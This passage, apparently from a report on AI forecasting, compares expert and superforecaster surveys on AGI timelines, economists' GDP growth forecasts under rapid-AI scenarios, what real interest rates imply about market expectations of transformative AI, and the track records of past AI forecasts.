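Looser definitions give still earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22.3 percent said such a system already exists, and another 24.3 percent expected one within two years. But more than half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

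### How much the definitions explain

Lifland has dated more than one milestone, so his forecasts show roughly how much the date depends on the definition. In January 2026 he expected an automated coder in early 2032 and AI that matches top experts at nearly all intellectual work about three years later. That second milestone is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, but his date for it was 15 years earlier than the panel's date for AGI. Most of the gap between him and the panel therefore comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, not from different definitions.

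The panel's date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and would be even later without that condition. The median expert gives AGI by 2100 an 80 percent chance. If the medians are treated as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s.

This makes the panel's answer hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' 2042. AI Impacts asked about something harder, because "every task" includes physical ones. Its respondents also answered about 16 months earlier, when AI was weaker, and gave a date with no condition attached. Each of these differences should have made their date later than the panel's. The gap must come from who answered or how the surveys worded their questions. The institute's panel includes people from outside AI research, and its members may expect a delay between AGI arriving and a majority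 agreeing that it exists.

Wording can have a large effect on the answers. AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every occupation, and the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. Taken literally, the two answers are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task can do the tasks in every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI experts suffer from such framing effects and may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

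Changes between survey rounds with the same wording are more informative than any single date, and AI Impacts' median forecast came 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024. That change is less impressive given that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 already saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 (Müller and Bostrom, 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). However, Müller and Bostrom required only that machines do most human professions as well as a typical person.

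Forecasts about a panel's opinions are also easy to misread. In 2025 the institute asked what share of its panel would describe AI progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and at first reported the answers as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises this reading. Suppose everyone expects progress to fall on the border between "moderate" and "rapid", with 80 percent of the panel choosing "moderate" and 20 percent "rapid". The average answer for "rapid" is 20 percent, even though nobody thinks there is a 20 percent chance that most of the panel will choose it. The institute later corrected its wording. Its AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

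### Why economists who expect powerful AI forecast modest growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can do years of research in months or days and outperform all freelance software engineers, and robots can help in any home or factory. The AI and robots must do all this as cheaply and reliably as people. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent.

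The table shows the median forecasts of yearly American GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Doubts about rapid AI progress explain little of the economists' caution. If the median economist became certain of the rapid scenario, their growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise by only one percentage point. No group's median forecast is close to the 30 percent annual growth that some economists have discussed. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about growth comes mainly from different beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it will exist.

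The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises the reasons economists gave for their forecasts. Many expected slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. People with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all this, and some of them doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure.

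Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth by 2030 but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when businesses would have had almost two decades to use the AI described in the rapid scenario. In the growth models that allow an explosion, growth accelerates once machines can do nearly all work, including research. Economists who forecast 3.5 percent growth must therefore either expect laws, scarce resources or essential human work to hold the economy back for a long time, or not have taken the scenario literally. In that scenario they expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62 percent today, so they still saw an important role for human labour.

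There is also a lot of uncertainty around the median. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1 to 7 percent. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known.

The institute's panel gave more dramatic answers when asked about AI's importance instead of GDP. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity by 2040, and another 35 percent chance that it would matter more. These answers are compatible with modest growth forecasts, because electricity and the other great inventions transformed daily life, yet American output per hour grew by less than 3 percent a year even during their best half-century.

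### What interest rates say about expected growth

Investors who expect an economic explosion should behave differently from those who don't. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to infer what markets believe about transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should make lenders scarcer and push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In a standard model,

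r = ρ + θg + p

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and p is the yearly risk of extinction. The factor θ shows how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. If people expect growth of 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If they expect 10 percent, it is 11 percent.

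In the post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly wrong.

The test works well against a confident forecast of explosive growth but can't detect a modest chance of it. If investors were sure that growth would rise from 2 to 10 percent in 15 years, the real rate on a 30-year loan would be 7 percent, using the numbers above. If they gave this a 20 percent chance, the rate would be about 3.5 percent, compared with 3 percent if they ruled it out. The effect is small partly because lenders value repayment most in futures where they are not rich. Government borrowing or an ageing population could easily move rates by half a point, so low rates are weak evidence against the view that explosive growth is possible but unlikely.

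Later work on how markets react to news found that long-term American bond yields fell on average around the major AI releases of 2023 and 2024. If the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen. They may have fallen because investors had expected even better models, or because the releases made investors less afraid of extreme outcomes.

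Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives another reason for interest rates to rise before transformative AI arrives. In his model, a household's wealth determines how much AI labour it will control, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. One-year rates rise to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. If he is right, low rates are even harder to reconcile with a widespread belief that transformative AI is near.

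Other objections go in the opposite direction. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only gives people more of what they already have, extra money will be worth less to them later. But if it brings a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, they may want to save for it, which would lower interest rates. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs also have a reason to save. Some people might ignore the risk of extinction and plan for survival, since their savings only matter if they survive.

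Interest rates could also stay too low for a long time even if some investors noticed the mistake. An investor who expects rates to jump in 2040 might have to hold a losing bet for years, and one who correctly predicts extinction would not be alive to spend the profit.

### Forecasters' track records

Panels of forecasters have recently underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts in the field 8.6 percent. But the tournament had 172 questions, so a few famous surprises can't show how accurate the forecasts were overall.

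AI also came close to a more recent forecast much earlier than expected. In spring 2026 the institute's panel forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80 percent success on METR's time-horizon test by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's average since 2019 but much slower than its recent trend, so they had apparently given too little weight to the recent acceleration.

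The 2025 panel also disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave this a probability of about 81 percent, and another quarter only 30 percent. If OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, AI solved one of them about 14 years before that date. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

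Forecasters who expected faster progress have overestimated its pace. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates its own research in 2027. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The group later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. At that pace, the superhuman coder that the scenario placed in March 2027 would arrive in early 2028. That is still far earlier than most panels would expect, so a forecast can be too fast and still be closer to the truth than more cautious ones.

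Kokotajlo's earlier record also looks good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls his 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. A single forecaster with a good record may also have been lucky, especially if people remember him because he was right.

Older predictions of imminent machine intelligence failed much more badly. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Today's forecasters have decades of test results to extrapolate,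 which Simon did not. But Simon also had real successes to point to, such as programs that proved theorems, and he wrongly assumed that other abilities would soon follow.

Test scores can mislead people about the economy in the same way. A forecaster who correctly predicted the Olympiad result has shown a good understanding of how fast AI is improving. That should make their forecast of an automated coder more credible, because it depends mostly on AI's ability. It should add much less credibility to their forecast of GDP growth, which also depends on what businesses, regulators and customers do. Economists disagree mainly about the effects of those decisions, so better forecasts of AI ability would leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

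Their forecasts of adoption will be easier to check. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected generative AI to assist with about 10 percent of American working hours by 2030, up from an estimated 3 percent in 2024. If the share passes 10 percent well before then, they will have underestimated how quickly people adopt AI. Slow adoption was the reason they gave most often for expecting modest growth.
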